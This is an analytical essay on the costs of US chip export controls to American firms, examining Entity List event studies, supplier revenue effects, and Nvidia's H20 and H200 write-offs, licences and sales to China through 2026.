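In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had restricted exports of its H20 chip to China. Its shares fell by 6.9% on a day when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 2.2%, according to I-Connect007's *Stocks Tumble as Nvidia Warns of Major Hit From U.S.-China Export Curbs* (2025). If α is zero and Nvidia's shares usually move one for one with the index (β = 1), the abnormal return is −6.9% + 2.2% = −4.7%. If they usually move twice as much as the index (β = 2), it is −6.9% + 4.4% = −2.5%, so the choice of β changes the estimated loss by almost half. I-Connect007 also attributes the fall in the index partly to Nvidia's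 own warning, in which case subtracting the market's movement removes some of the effect being measured. This problem matters much less when BIS lists a single customer of a medium-sized supplier.

Crosignani and colleagues used a more elaborate version, which also allows for the fact that returns tend to be different for small companies and for companies with low share prices relative to their assets. A second version also allows for differences in returns linked to profitability and investment. They estimated each share's normal behaviour from the period between 150 and 50 trading days before the announcement, then added up the daily abnormal returns around the announcement to get a cumulative abnormal return.

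From the announcement day to 20 trading days later, the average cumulative abnormal return was −2.5% in the simpler version and −2.7% in the other. Most of the fall came in the first few days, and the shares did not recover within the period. Returns varied widely between events, with the supplier's shares doing at least 2.3% better than expected in a quarter of them and at least 8% worse in another quarter.

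Some of the fall may have had another cause. In the simpler version, suppliers' shares had already lost 1.1% relative to expectations in the ten days before the announcement. At that rate, they would have lost another 2.3% over the next 21 trading days, nearly the whole estimate. In the second version, the earlier loss was only 0.7%, and the authors conclude that nothing unusual happened before the announcements. The timing supports them, since a gradual decline would not produce a sudden drop in the first few days. Investors who heard about a listing in advance may also have caused the early losses.

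### From 2.5% to $130 billion

The authors estimate that the average supplier lost $857 million. If that is 2.5% of its value, the average supplier was worth about $34 billion. The total loss for 156 suppliers would be $134 billion, which the authors report as $130 billion.

This multiplication assumes that large firms lost the same percentage as small ones. Suppose one supplier is worth $66 billion and loses 1%, and another is worth $2 billion and loses 4%. Their average loss is 2.5% and their average value is $34 billion, so the calculation gives a total of $1.7 billion. But they actually lost $660 million and $80 million, or $740 million together. A listed customer is likely to matter less to a very large supplier, so the $130 billion could be much too high. On the other hand, the calculation counts each supplier once, although some lost value at several listings. Multiplying by the 250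 events instead would give $214 billion. Adding up each firm's own dollar loss at each event would avoid both problems.

The $130 billion is a total loss of market value, not an annual cost. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect in all future years, and the listings took place over more than a decade. If investors discount future profits at 8% a year, a permanent loss of about $10 billion in annual profits would reduce market value by $130 billion.

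### Sales, jobs and bank loans

The New York Fed study used difference-in-differences to test whether investors were right to expect lower profits. For each round of listings, it compared the affected suppliers, from three years before to three years after, with firms matched by industry and size that also exported to China but had no blacklisted customer at the time.

Suppose an affected supplier's revenue grows from $100 million to $104 million, while revenue at similar firms grows from $100 million to $114 million. The method attributes a loss of $10 million to the listing, even though the supplier's revenue rose.

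Relative to similar firms, affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Their cash flow fell by a fifth of its average level and their operating profit by a quarter, although the profit estimate is less certain. According to confidential Federal Reserve records on 71 affected firms, banks lent them about 47% less in term loans, which a firm repays on a fixed schedule. Banks also charged them higher interest margins and gave them less time to repay. The firms' credit lines did not change significantly.

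The fall in revenue is surprisingly large. On average, only about 9% of an affected supplier's customers were Chinese, and that share fell by roughly 30%. If every customer bought the same amount, this loss would reduce revenue by about 3%. The lost Chinese customers may have bought much more than the rest, which is plausible for a company like Huawei, or something else may have been hurting the same suppliers.

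The choice of events could have contributed. When BIS had listed several parts of the same Chinese group, the researchers kept a supplier in this part of the analysis only if the first listing was also the one that hit its shares hardest. They did this to leave out listings of unimportant subsidiaries. But shares also fall when investors learn that sales are going badly for other reasons, so the rule may tend to keep firms whose revenue was about to drop anyway. It excluded only 17 of 156 cases, and the researchers report that including them gives similar but noisier results.

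Capital spending on buildings and equipment did not fall significantly. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), the authors' summary for general readers, infers that controls hurt short-term profits more than long-term investment. That may be true of a firm with factories, but a chip designer that outsources manufacturing invests mainly in research, and the study did not measure research spending. The study therefore cannot show whether lost sales slowed American technology, which matters most if the controls are meant to preserve a lead.

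### Customers who were never on the lists

The study found no sign that suppliers replaced their blacklisted customers within three years. Their number of customers fell by about 13% relative to similar firms. They gained no significant number of American customers, and the shares of their customers in the European Union and in allied Asian countries did not rise. They may have sold more to existing customers, which a count of customers would not show, but the fall in their revenue suggests that any such sales did not make up the loss.

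Three years may be too short to tell whether suppliers recover. Basker and Kamal (2025), in *Food Fight*, studied American food exporters after Russia banned their products in 2014. Firms that had depended heavily on Russia were less likely to survive, but the survivors' losses had disappeared five years after the ban. Food is probably easier to sell elsewhere than a component designed for one maker's telecoms equipment, so technology suppliers might need longer.

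Affected suppliers also withdrew from Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, ending 50% to 75% more relationships with them than similar firms did. They formed fewer new relationships in China as well. Crosignani and colleagues put that decline at 60% to 68%, but this appears to be an arithmetic error. They calculate the percentage change by taking the exponential of the estimated coefficient and subtracting one. For their coefficients of −0.523 and −0.472, that gives declines of 41% and 38%. The larger percentages result from leaving out the minus signs.

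The absolute numbers are small. Affected suppliers ended about one relationship with an unlisted Chinese customer every two years and gained just over one new Chinese customer a year. On that basis, a listing led a supplier to lose roughly one extra unlisted customer every three or four years and to miss out on one potential new customer every two years. The true losses could be smaller, because a supplier that stops mentioning its Chinese customers in public may appear in the database to have dropped them.

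The study offers two explanations. Suppliers may have feared that an unlisted customer would resell goods to a blacklisted one, which can make the American exporter liable. Refusing the sale was over-compliance if it was lawful and the customer would have kept the goods. Or the listing may have been a "wake-up call" that made suppliers expect more controls, in which case they were avoiding customers they might soon have to give up anyway.

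How much of the lost business BIS could recover depends on why suppliers dropped unlisted customers. If suppliers feared resale, BIS could recover some of it, with little risk to security, by telling them which customer checks are sufficient. If they feared future listings, clearer rules would not help much. Some of the dropped customers may also have been reselling goods. The study does not divide the losses between listed and unlisted customers, so the share of the $130 billion that came from over-compliance is unknown.

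Basker and Kamal, who also wrote *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, the study of controls on Russia, calculate that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so over-compliance now threatens a larger part of trade. Lawful sales can also disappear because a firm cannot practically separate them from forbidden ones. In June 2026 BIS ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Lawfare reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans. The effect on lawful customers was much the same as that of over-compliance, although Anthropic was not being overcautious.

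### How blacklisted Chinese firms found other suppliers

Blacklisted Chinese firms replaced the suppliers they lost. They ended more relationships with American suppliers than other Chinese firms did, and formed about 50% to 60% more new ones with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. The authors suggest that state ownership may have helped Chinese firms reorganise faster than American ones.

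Foreign firms seem to have gained as well. Revenue at companies in allied countries that already supplied the blacklisted firms rose by 14% to 17% compared with similar companies, though their operating profit did not rise significantly. The study's example is ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, which kept selling to some blacklisted firms until the Dutch government intervened. But even 14% is a large increase in total revenue to come from one group of customers, so these suppliers may also have been growing faster for other reasons.

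A firm can keep the same number of suppliers and still get worse supplies. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses financial records for 2012 to 2024, including those of privately owned companies. It estimates that being put on the Entity List reduced a Chinese firm's revenue by 58%, its employment by 33% and its assets by 36%, compared with unlisted firms. Measures of firms' ability to pay their debts did not change significantly. The listings therefore seem to have made Chinese firms smaller without putting them out of business.

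The 58% does not measure China's loss, however. If an unlisted Chinese competitor took over a listed firm's sales, the gap between their revenues would widen by twice the amount that changed hands. Albertson and colleagues also could not see whether listed firms had moved business into newly created companies, which would show up as lost revenue too. The effect on the country could therefore be much smaller than the firms' losses, and some of those losses may have led to more Chinese research.

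### Whether the suppliers' losses are a national cost

The American results have the same problem. Suppose affected suppliers lose 4% of their revenue and the comparison firms gain 4% by taking over the Chinese customers those suppliers dropped. The study would report a loss of 8%, although American firms as a whole might have lost nothing. If the comparison firms instead became wary of China themselves, their sales would fall too, and the study would underestimate the harm.

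Market value is an incomplete measure of national cost. Foreigners own some of the shares, so part of the loss falls outside the United States. American customers may also get scarce components sooner if suppliers cannot send them to China. But share prices reflect profits after tax, so they leave out the government's lost revenue, as well as the wages of people who lose their jobs. Adding lost profits to the $130 billion would count the same loss twice, because shares fall when investors expect lower profits.

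Investors' expectations also distort the estimate. If a listing would cost a supplier $1 billion and investors already think it 60% likely, the supplier's market value will fall by only $400 million when BIS announces it, and the event study will miss the other $600 million. But if the announcement also convinces investors that BIS will list other customers next year, the shares will fall by more than this listing alone would justify. Both errors affect the $130 billion figure, in unknown proportions.

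Crosignani and colleagues address two other possible causes of the losses. One is the tariffs that the United States and China imposed on each other's goods during the trade war of 2018 and 2019. They answer that the tariffs applied to broad groups of products and did not single out the suppliers of particular Chinese companies. Since they compare firms of similar size within an industry, all of which exported to China, the tariffs should have affected the suppliers and the comparison firms alike. This argument is convincing to the extent that each industry is uniform, but the study defines industries broadly. One category, electronic and electrical equipment, includes both chipmakers and makers of household appliances, whose products may have faced quite different tariffs.

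They give a similar answer about the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised chipmaking in the United States. The act applied to many firms besides the affected suppliers, and it came at the very end of their study period. The second point is stronger, because a law passed in August 2022 cannot explain losses after listings in 2019 or 2020.

In *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Macchiavelli used the study he had co-written to argue that controls can do more harm than good. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS accepted that American firms lose sales, but replied that what matters is their position relative to foreign competitors. They worried less about the loss of a sale to Huawei than about a foreign firm making that sale and China catching up sooner as a result. They also argued that China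 was already trying to become self-sufficient before the current controls, so critics should ask whether it would have advanced faster without them. The study cannot be used to answer that question, because it did not measure technical progress in either country. But its findings about allied suppliers support Girishankar and Borman's concern about foreign competitors, and the two conclude that the United States must coordinate controls with its allies.

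### Later studies and the chip rules

The New York Fed study combines listings from 2010 to 2022, and the affected suppliers include makers of industrial machinery as well as electronics firms. It is mostly not about the chip rules of October 2022, though readers often treat it as if it were. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, for example, describes the 2.5% fall and the $130 billion loss as the stock market's response to the rules announced on October 7, 2022.

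Applying the same method to the chip rules would be difficult. The rules restricted products for the whole of China, so they affected most of the industry at once and left few similar firms for comparison. Each set of rules also has only one announcement date, whereas the New York Fed study could average out unrelated news over 250 events. Many of the same companies were also responding to the CHIPS Act. *Winners and losers of the technological war* (Kovács and Szunomár, 2026) used abnormal returns to study how chip companies' shares responded to five steps in the making of that law, but it examined subsidies, not export controls.

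CSIS notes that an index of 30 large chip companies fell by 8% after the October 2022 announcement and by 3% after BIS tightened the rules a year later. These are raw changes, not abnormal returns, and chip shares were already falling before the first announcement, as Carpenter (2022) reported in *Chip companies are already slumping*. The index later recovered, but it might have risen further without the rules, so the recovery does not prove that they cost nothing.

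*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study by economists at the European Commission's research center, uses trade statistics instead of share prices to examine four rounds of these rules between 2020 and 2023. The economists compared exports of restricted products to China with exports of the same products to other countries and exports of unrestricted chip products to China. They estimate that the rules reduced American chip exports to China by 21%, about as much as an export tax of 4% to 7% would have. They found no significant change in American exports of chipmaking equipment, but other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year.

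The estimate for American chips is only marginally significant, and exports to China began to fall in late 2021, well before the main rules. The comparison could also exaggerate the effect if American firms sold the same chips elsewhere, since that would raise the baseline exports. Bonnet and colleagues checked Southeast Asia, the most obvious alternative destination, and found no significant increase in exports there.

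Trade statistics are also a poor guide to what American firms lost, because they record where goods are shipped from, not which company earns the profit. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made mainly in Taiwan, so a cancelled shipment to China may appear as a fall in Taiwan's exports. Bonnet and colleagues found that Taiwan's chip exports to China fell after the American rules, which they attribute to Taiwan's close ties with the American industry. Some of the lost sales probably belonged to American designers.

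## Company accounts: write-offs, foregone sales and the licences of 2025 and 2026

Company accounts come closer than trade statistics to showing what American firms lost in China, because a company knows which orders it had to cancel. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge and $2.5 billion worth of chips that it could not ship, and it expected to lose another $8 billion in sales by the end of July. These figures measure different things, and none of them equals the profit that Nvidia lost, though people often quote such figures interchangeably as the cost of a control.

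### Four ways to count a cancelled order

Suppose a company makes a chip for $4,000 and sells it to Chinese customers for $10,000. A new control forces it to cancel an order for 1,000 chips. Four figures could describe the loss:

- The inventory charge is what the company has spent, or promised to its suppliers, on chips that it no longer expects to sell. If all 1,000 chips are in its warehouse, the charge is $4 million.
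- Revenue not earned is the price of the cancelled order, $10 million.
- Profit not earned is that revenue minus whatever the company saves by not filling the order. If it has not started making the chips, it saves $4 million and loses $6 million. If the chips are finished and nobody else wants them, it saves nothing and loses the full $10 million.
- Profit not earned after resale allows for what the company does instead. If it uses the same factory time to make 1,000 chips for other customers, at a profit of $5,500 each, it recovers $5.5 million of the $6 million and loses only $500,000.

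Adding the inventory charge to the lost revenue counts the cost of making the chips twice, because the customer's $10 million would have covered that cost. Only profit after resale measures the difference between what the company earned and what it would have earned without the control, and it is the only one of these figures that the company does not have to publish.

### What Nvidia lost on the H20

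Nvidia developed the H20 after BIS restricted two faster chips in late 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, it sold very well in China because it outperformed most chips that Chinese factories could make in volume and because Chinese developers preferred CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. The government justified the licence requirement by citing the risk that Chinese buyers would use the H20 in a supercomputer. It told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

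For the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025, Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion before the licence requirement took effect on April 9, and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship afterwards. At the average pace before the requirement, Nvidia would have sold about $1.1 billion of H20s in the last 18 of the quarter's 91 days, less than half of the amount it reported as unshipped. Deliveries may simply have been uneven, but Chinese customers may also have been buying early because they expected a ban. If so, some of those orders would have come later, or not at all, without the threat of a control.

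The $8 billion loss for the following quarter was a forecast (Alpha Spread's record of Nvidia's May 2025 earnings call). Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors on the August call that H20 revenue had fallen by about $4 billion from the previous quarter (AllMind's *Q2 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*). The figures differ because the $4 billion is measured against a quarter in which the control had already reduced sales, and the $8 billion against a quarter with no licence requirement. The fall in sales was therefore only about half the company's own estimate of its loss.

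The charge, the unshipped chips and the forecast loss add up to $15 billion, but this total counts some costs twice. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 71.3% that quarter excluding the charge. If the H20 earned the same margin, the $10.5 billion in lost sales would have covered about $3 billion of manufacturing costs and left about $7.5 billion of gross profit. Those manufacturing costs were probably already part of the $4.5 billion charge. In that case, the loss before any resale was $7.5 billion plus $4.5 billion, or about $12 billion. If the H20 earned a thinner margin than Nvidia's other products, the overlap was larger and the loss smaller.

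Nvidia recovered a little of this. In August 2025 Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China in the previous quarter, but about $650 million in sales elsewhere, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the charge. Its data center revenue still grew by 5% that quarter, which suggests that other customers bought much of what it could make.

AMD's MI308 came under the same requirement. AMD said it would apply for licences but could not be sure of getting them. In an April 2025 filing, it estimated that the requirement could lead to charges of up to about $800 million for inventory and purchase commitments. This figure, too, covered the cost of unsold goods, not lost sales or profits.

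### The licences, from the H20 to the H200

The government reversed its decision on both chips in July 2025 and began reviewing licence applications late that month. By August 27 some of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licences, but the company had not shipped anything under them, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The White House also announced that it would take 15% of the sales, under a deal that AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025) called unusual. Officials had not written this payment into any regulation, and Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

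Kress said in August 2025 that Nvidia could earn as much as $5 billion from the H20 in the next quarter if geopolitical issues eased (Fortune, 2025). It earned about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the November call. Kress told investors that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and growing competition in China (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*).

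On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would collect 25% of the proceeds. AMD and Intel would receive permission to sell similar chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved these chips to case-by-case review, on several conditions. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay any US customer's order or divert factory capacity from American users. Their shipments of a given chip to China could not exceed half their shipments of it to American users. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use them remotely.

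BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year as a result and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or roughly 17 minutes per application. This estimate covers filling in forms but excludes the 25% payment and most of the work of meeting the conditions.

The payment takes the form of an import tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government charges this tariff when the H200s enter the United States for inspection, before they go to China. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) said it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

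The tariff is a cost to Nvidia but a gain to American taxpayers. Suppose an H200 costs $6,000 to make and sells for $20,000, and the tariff is 25% of the sale price. Nvidia keeps a profit of $9,000 and the Treasury receives $5,000. If BIS refuses the licence and Nvidia has no other buyer, Nvidia loses its $9,000 and the Treasury its $5,000, so the country loses $14,000. The company's accounts therefore understate the national cost of a refusal. A 15% or 25% payment keeps chips out of China only if it makes the sale unprofitable for Nvidia.

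Licences did not quickly lead to sales. On February 24, 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. By then his department had approved about $10 billion worth of H200 licences, according to Legis1.

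Sales rose in the following months. On November 17, 2026, Kress, by then also interim chief executive, announced that in the quarter that ended in October Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. She said the shipments had stopped but did not explain why (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Two days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the government's licensing figures. The Commerce Department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million.

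### Which government stopped the sale

The 2.5 million chips that companies asked to ship but had no approval for were not necessarily sales lost to American controls, because a sale also needed Beijing's consent. In its August 2026 report, Nvidia stated that the Chinese government had restricted sales of the H200 and that the company had been unable to sell all the products for which it had licences. If Chinese buyers could not take delivery of the approved chips, approving another 2.5 million would have added few sales, if any.

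The number of chips requested is also a poor measure of demand. Applying costs a seller little compared with the value of a large order, so a company that expects BIS to cut its request has reason to ask for more than it needs. Several suppliers may also apply to serve the same customer.

Even chips that were approved and shipped may not have reached their buyers. Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company's Hopper sales to China between late April and late October were less than $3.3 billion. That would be under $5,500 for each of those chips, far below the usual price of an H200. Some of the chips may have come through other sellers,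 or the number may be too high.

Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on the H200 in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, which began in late January 2026, because demand for the chip had fallen. The larger H20 charge had a different cause. In April 2025 Washington stopped H20 sales that Chinese customers wanted and Beijing still permitted, whereas in 2026 Washington had issued licences for the H200 and Beijing limited their use. An estimate of what American controls cost should therefore include the H20 charge but exclude most of the H200 charge, although the inspections and the tariff may have discouraged some buyers.

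When the American and Chinese governments both block a sale, it would not go ahead even if one of them allowed it. In that case, the American control costs the seller nothing extra, and it does not deny China any chips that Beijing would have let in.

Beijing's policy may also have been partly a response to earlier controls. The sales that Beijing blocked in 2026 are not a cost of the American rules if the comparison is a world in which BIS had issued the same rules since 2022 but no H200 licences. Some of them might be if the comparison is a world without chip controls, because a Chinese government that had never lost access to Nvidia's chips might have been less eager to replace them. James Mulvenon, an expert on the Chinese military whose research helped persuade the first Trump administration to restrict SMIC, doubts that the licences change much. He points out that China has made clear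 it does not want to depend on Nvidia or other Western suppliers in the long term, whatever Washington decides. He may be right about the aim, but controls could still have made China pursue it faster.

The end of the shipments is just as hard to classify. If Nvidia gave up because Beijing kept blocking deliveries, the loss is not a cost of American policy. If it gave up because Congress was investigating how its chips reached China, the decision resembles over-compliance, since the sales were lawful and licensed. Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls on the same day. That fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

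### A seller with more orders than chips

Losing a market costs a company less if other customers are waiting. Suppose two companies each spend $4,000 to make a chip that sells for $11,000 in China and $10,000 elsewhere. Each has orders for 100,000 chips from China and 400,000 from elsewhere. One company can make 600,000 chips, enough to fill every order. The other can make only 400,000, and without an export control it would serve its Chinese customers first because they pay more.

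| | Seller with spare capacity | Seller short of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold without the control | 100,000 to China, 400,000 elsewhere | 100,000 to China, 300,000 elsewhere |
| Chips sold with the control | 400,000 elsewhere | 400,000 elsewhere |
| Chinese revenue lost | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Total revenue lost | $1.1 billion | $100 million |
| Profit lost | $700 million | $100 million |

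Both companies could truthfully tell investors that the control had cost them $1.1 billion in Chinese sales. It keeps 100,000 of each company's chips from Chinese buyers, but costs the first company $7,000 per chip and the second $1,000. The second company's other customers also get 100,000 chips they would not otherwise have had. If those customers are American AI developers, the control adds to American computing power as well as limiting China's, a benefit that does not appear in the seller's accounts.

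For much of this period, Nvidia has looked like the seller short of capacity. When H20 orders did not arrive in late 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that cloud GPUs were "sold out" (Nvidia). A year later, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from Hopper sales to China, about 2% of its data center revenue of $107.6 billion, a figure from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter without any such sales. Analysts had expected about $125 billion on average, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*.

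The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November 2026 rule on rented chips might take $44 billion to $62 billion off Nvidia's data center revenue in the following year, while Kress expected no effect on total revenue because so many customers were waiting for the company's newest chips. The two estimates can both be correct, because Nvidia could lose sales to the affected data centers and sell the same number of chips to other customers. Kress had an obvious interest in reassuring investors, but Nvidia's order backlog makes her claim plausible for the near future.

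The argument is weaker over longer periods, because a company can order more capacity. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, and it might have ordered still more if it could have counted on Chinese customers. Suppose the second company in the table would have secured capacity for another 50,000 chips if it had been allowed to sell to China. It would have sold 100,000 chips there and 350,000 elsewhere, and made a profit of $2.8 billion. With the control it earns $2.4 billion, so the control costs it $400 million, four times as much as when capacity was fixed. If its suppliers could not provide more capacity at any price, the loss would again be $100 million.

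Selling to waiting customers may also only postpone the loss. If a customer who would have received chips in June gets them in January because Nvidia can't sell them to China, Nvidia sells more in January but has one order fewer to fill in June. Once the queue has cleared, the control costs Nvidia a sale unless it has found enough new customers.

Nvidia also cannot always turn one chip into another. It wrote off $0.4 billion on the H200 in a period when it could not make enough of its newer products, so the shortage did not create buyers for everything it had in stock. Some of its customers lack electricity or finance rather than chips, so the GPUs that Chinese companies cannot buy do not help them. In its August 2026 report, Nvidia warned that shortages of land, power and capital could limit its future revenue.

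The January 2026 rule complicates the supply argument for both sides, because an exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American users. If that is true, refusing the licence frees no chips for American customers, and the seller has to find a buyer in another country or lose the profit. If it is false, the licence lets China have chips that American companies were waiting for. Congress considered a more direct solution, which was to require chip companies to offer their products to American buyers first. Nvidia opposed the requirement, and lawmakers dropped it from the defence bill for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

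### Chips sold through other countries

Nvidia's accounts do not show how much it earns from Chinese users. The company assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer is headquartered, and warns that the final customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. Direct customers include distributors and manufacturers that build Nvidia's chips into servers. If a Taiwanese manufacturer builds a server for a data center in Malaysia that rents it to a company in Beijing, Nvidia records the sale under Taiwan.

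This can distort estimates of both the cost and the effect of a control. Suppose a control ends $5 billion of Nvidia's direct sales to China, but Chinese users get $3 billion worth of the same chips through resellers and rented servers abroad. Nvidia's sales to China fall by $5 billion, but its total sales fall by only $2 billion, and Chinese users lose access to only $2 billion worth of chips. An analyst who relied on the China figure would overstate both the cost to Nvidia and the effect on Chinese users by $3 billion.

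The two errors are the same size in this example, so the estimated cost per chip denied to China would still be correct. That changes if the intermediaries charge more. A Chinese company that pays a smuggler twice the normal price can buy fewer chips with its budget, but Nvidia earns only the normal price per chip. The control then burdens China more than it burdens Nvidia.

The Jefferies estimate of $44 billion to $62 billion gives some idea of how large this indirect trade might be. The range includes $50 billion, Huang's figure for the annual size of the Chinese AI market when he told investors in 2025 that it was "effectively closed to U.S. industry" (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)). Some customers in that market may have continued to buy from Nvidia through data centers abroad. The comparison is rough because the figures refer to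 different years and the rule could also stop sales to data centers with mostly non-Chinese customers.

Some of the indirect trade was smuggling. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought chips from Nvidia, diverted some of them to China. Huang said in written testimony to Congress in December 2026 that Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that it expected to divert them. He also accepted that some chips had reached China, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee (The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*). Nvidia earns the same from a diverted chip as from one that stays in Singapore, so readers of its accounts cannot tell how many chips were diverted.

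Chinese companies also bought chips for their subsidiaries abroad. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that such purchases needed a licence wherever the subsidiary was (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). But the guidance let companies that had bought chips without a licence keep using them until further notice. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, criticised BIS for not also requiring chipmakers to check that their products would not end up with such subsidiaries.

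Nvidia reported only modest losses in some quarters, partly because it still made indirect sales that a stricter control would have stopped. Stricter enforcement would keep more chips from Chinese users, but it would probably also cost Nvidia more unless the company could sell those chips to waiting customers elsewhere. It is therefore wrong to combine the low cost of a leaky control with the effect expected of a strict one.

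### Customers who learn to do without Nvidia

Huang's main objection to the controls is their long-term effect. He argues that companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips will buy Chinese ones and adapt their software to them. Their engineers would then stop writing for CUDA and write tools for Huawei's chips, making those chips more useful to other customers. With little American competition in China, Huawei could sell enough chips to pay for better ones and eventually compete with Nvidia in other countries. Huang told investors that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, agreed, saying in 2025 that the United States would have lost if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years.

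If this is right, the sales that Nvidia loses in a single quarter are a small part of the cost. Suppose a Chinese customer would bring in $100 million of profit each quarter, and a control drives it away for ten years. Discounted at 8% a year, the lost profit is worth about $2.7 billion today, or 27 times one quarter's profit. But if the Chinese government would have made the customer switch to domestic chips after two years anyway, the control costs Nvidia only about $700 million. The long-term cost therefore depends heavily on what the Chinese government would have done without the controls.

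Critics doubt that sales would keep China dependent. Stewart Baker, a former official at the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, called the idea "a delusion" because he expects China to keep building its own industry whatever the United States sells it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, opposes sales because he thinks they would help China's chip industry, the opposite of Huang's prediction. Huang and Amodei both have commercial interests, since Nvidia wants to sell more chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and needs chips itself. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, refused to meet Huang in December 2025 because he did not consider him an objective source on whether to sell to China.

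The licences of 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence, most of which favours the critics. When Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, Beijing limited purchases of both, which it had little reason to do if it wanted to remain a customer. Chinese companies seem to have been keener, since exporters asked for permission to send them 3.4 million chips in six months. Huang may therefore be right that many Chinese developers would have kept using CUDA, but their government could overrule them. He could also answer that three years of restrictions had given Beijing more confidence in domestic chips by the time the licences came, and Kress did report growing competition in China. Settling the point would require knowing whether Beijing would have restricted Nvidia's chips in 2025 if the United States had never restricted them.

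A Chinese developer who rents Nvidia's GPUs in Malaysia still writes for CUDA, so a control that stops imports but allows rental may preserve much of the loyalty that Huang wants to keep. The November 2026 rule removes more of this access than earlier rules did, which gives Chinese developers more reason to move to Huawei's software. The rule may cost Nvidia little while other customers are waiting for its chips, but its cost after the shortage ends is uncertain.

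After the July 2025 decision on the H20, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, proposed a compromise. BIS would let American firms sell chips slightly better than the best that China could make in volume, and would raise the limit as Chinese chips improved. American companies could then compete for Chinese customers while giving them little they could not get at home. Huang, however, told reporters in December 2025 that China would not accept degraded chips. The H20 was a degraded chip, and its sales to China hardly recovered after Washington began licensing it again, while Beijing was discouraging buyers. But earlier in 2025 Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of it in ten weeks, so Chinese customers were willing to buy a weaker American chip as long as both governments let them.

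## Projections of lost sales and research, and what firms then spent

A chip company that loses Chinese customers can pay its shareholders less or do less research. The choice matters if the controls are meant to preserve a lead over China, because less research means a smaller lead. Since 2019, industry groups and think tanks have forecast heavy losses, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

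### Why sales pay for research

Much of the cost of an advanced chip comes before the first sale. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* quotes McKinsey's estimate that designing a 5-nanometer chip costs about $540 million, compared with $175 million for a 10-nanometer one. Building the production lines costs billions more. Each additional chip is cheap by comparison, so profits depend on how many the company sells.

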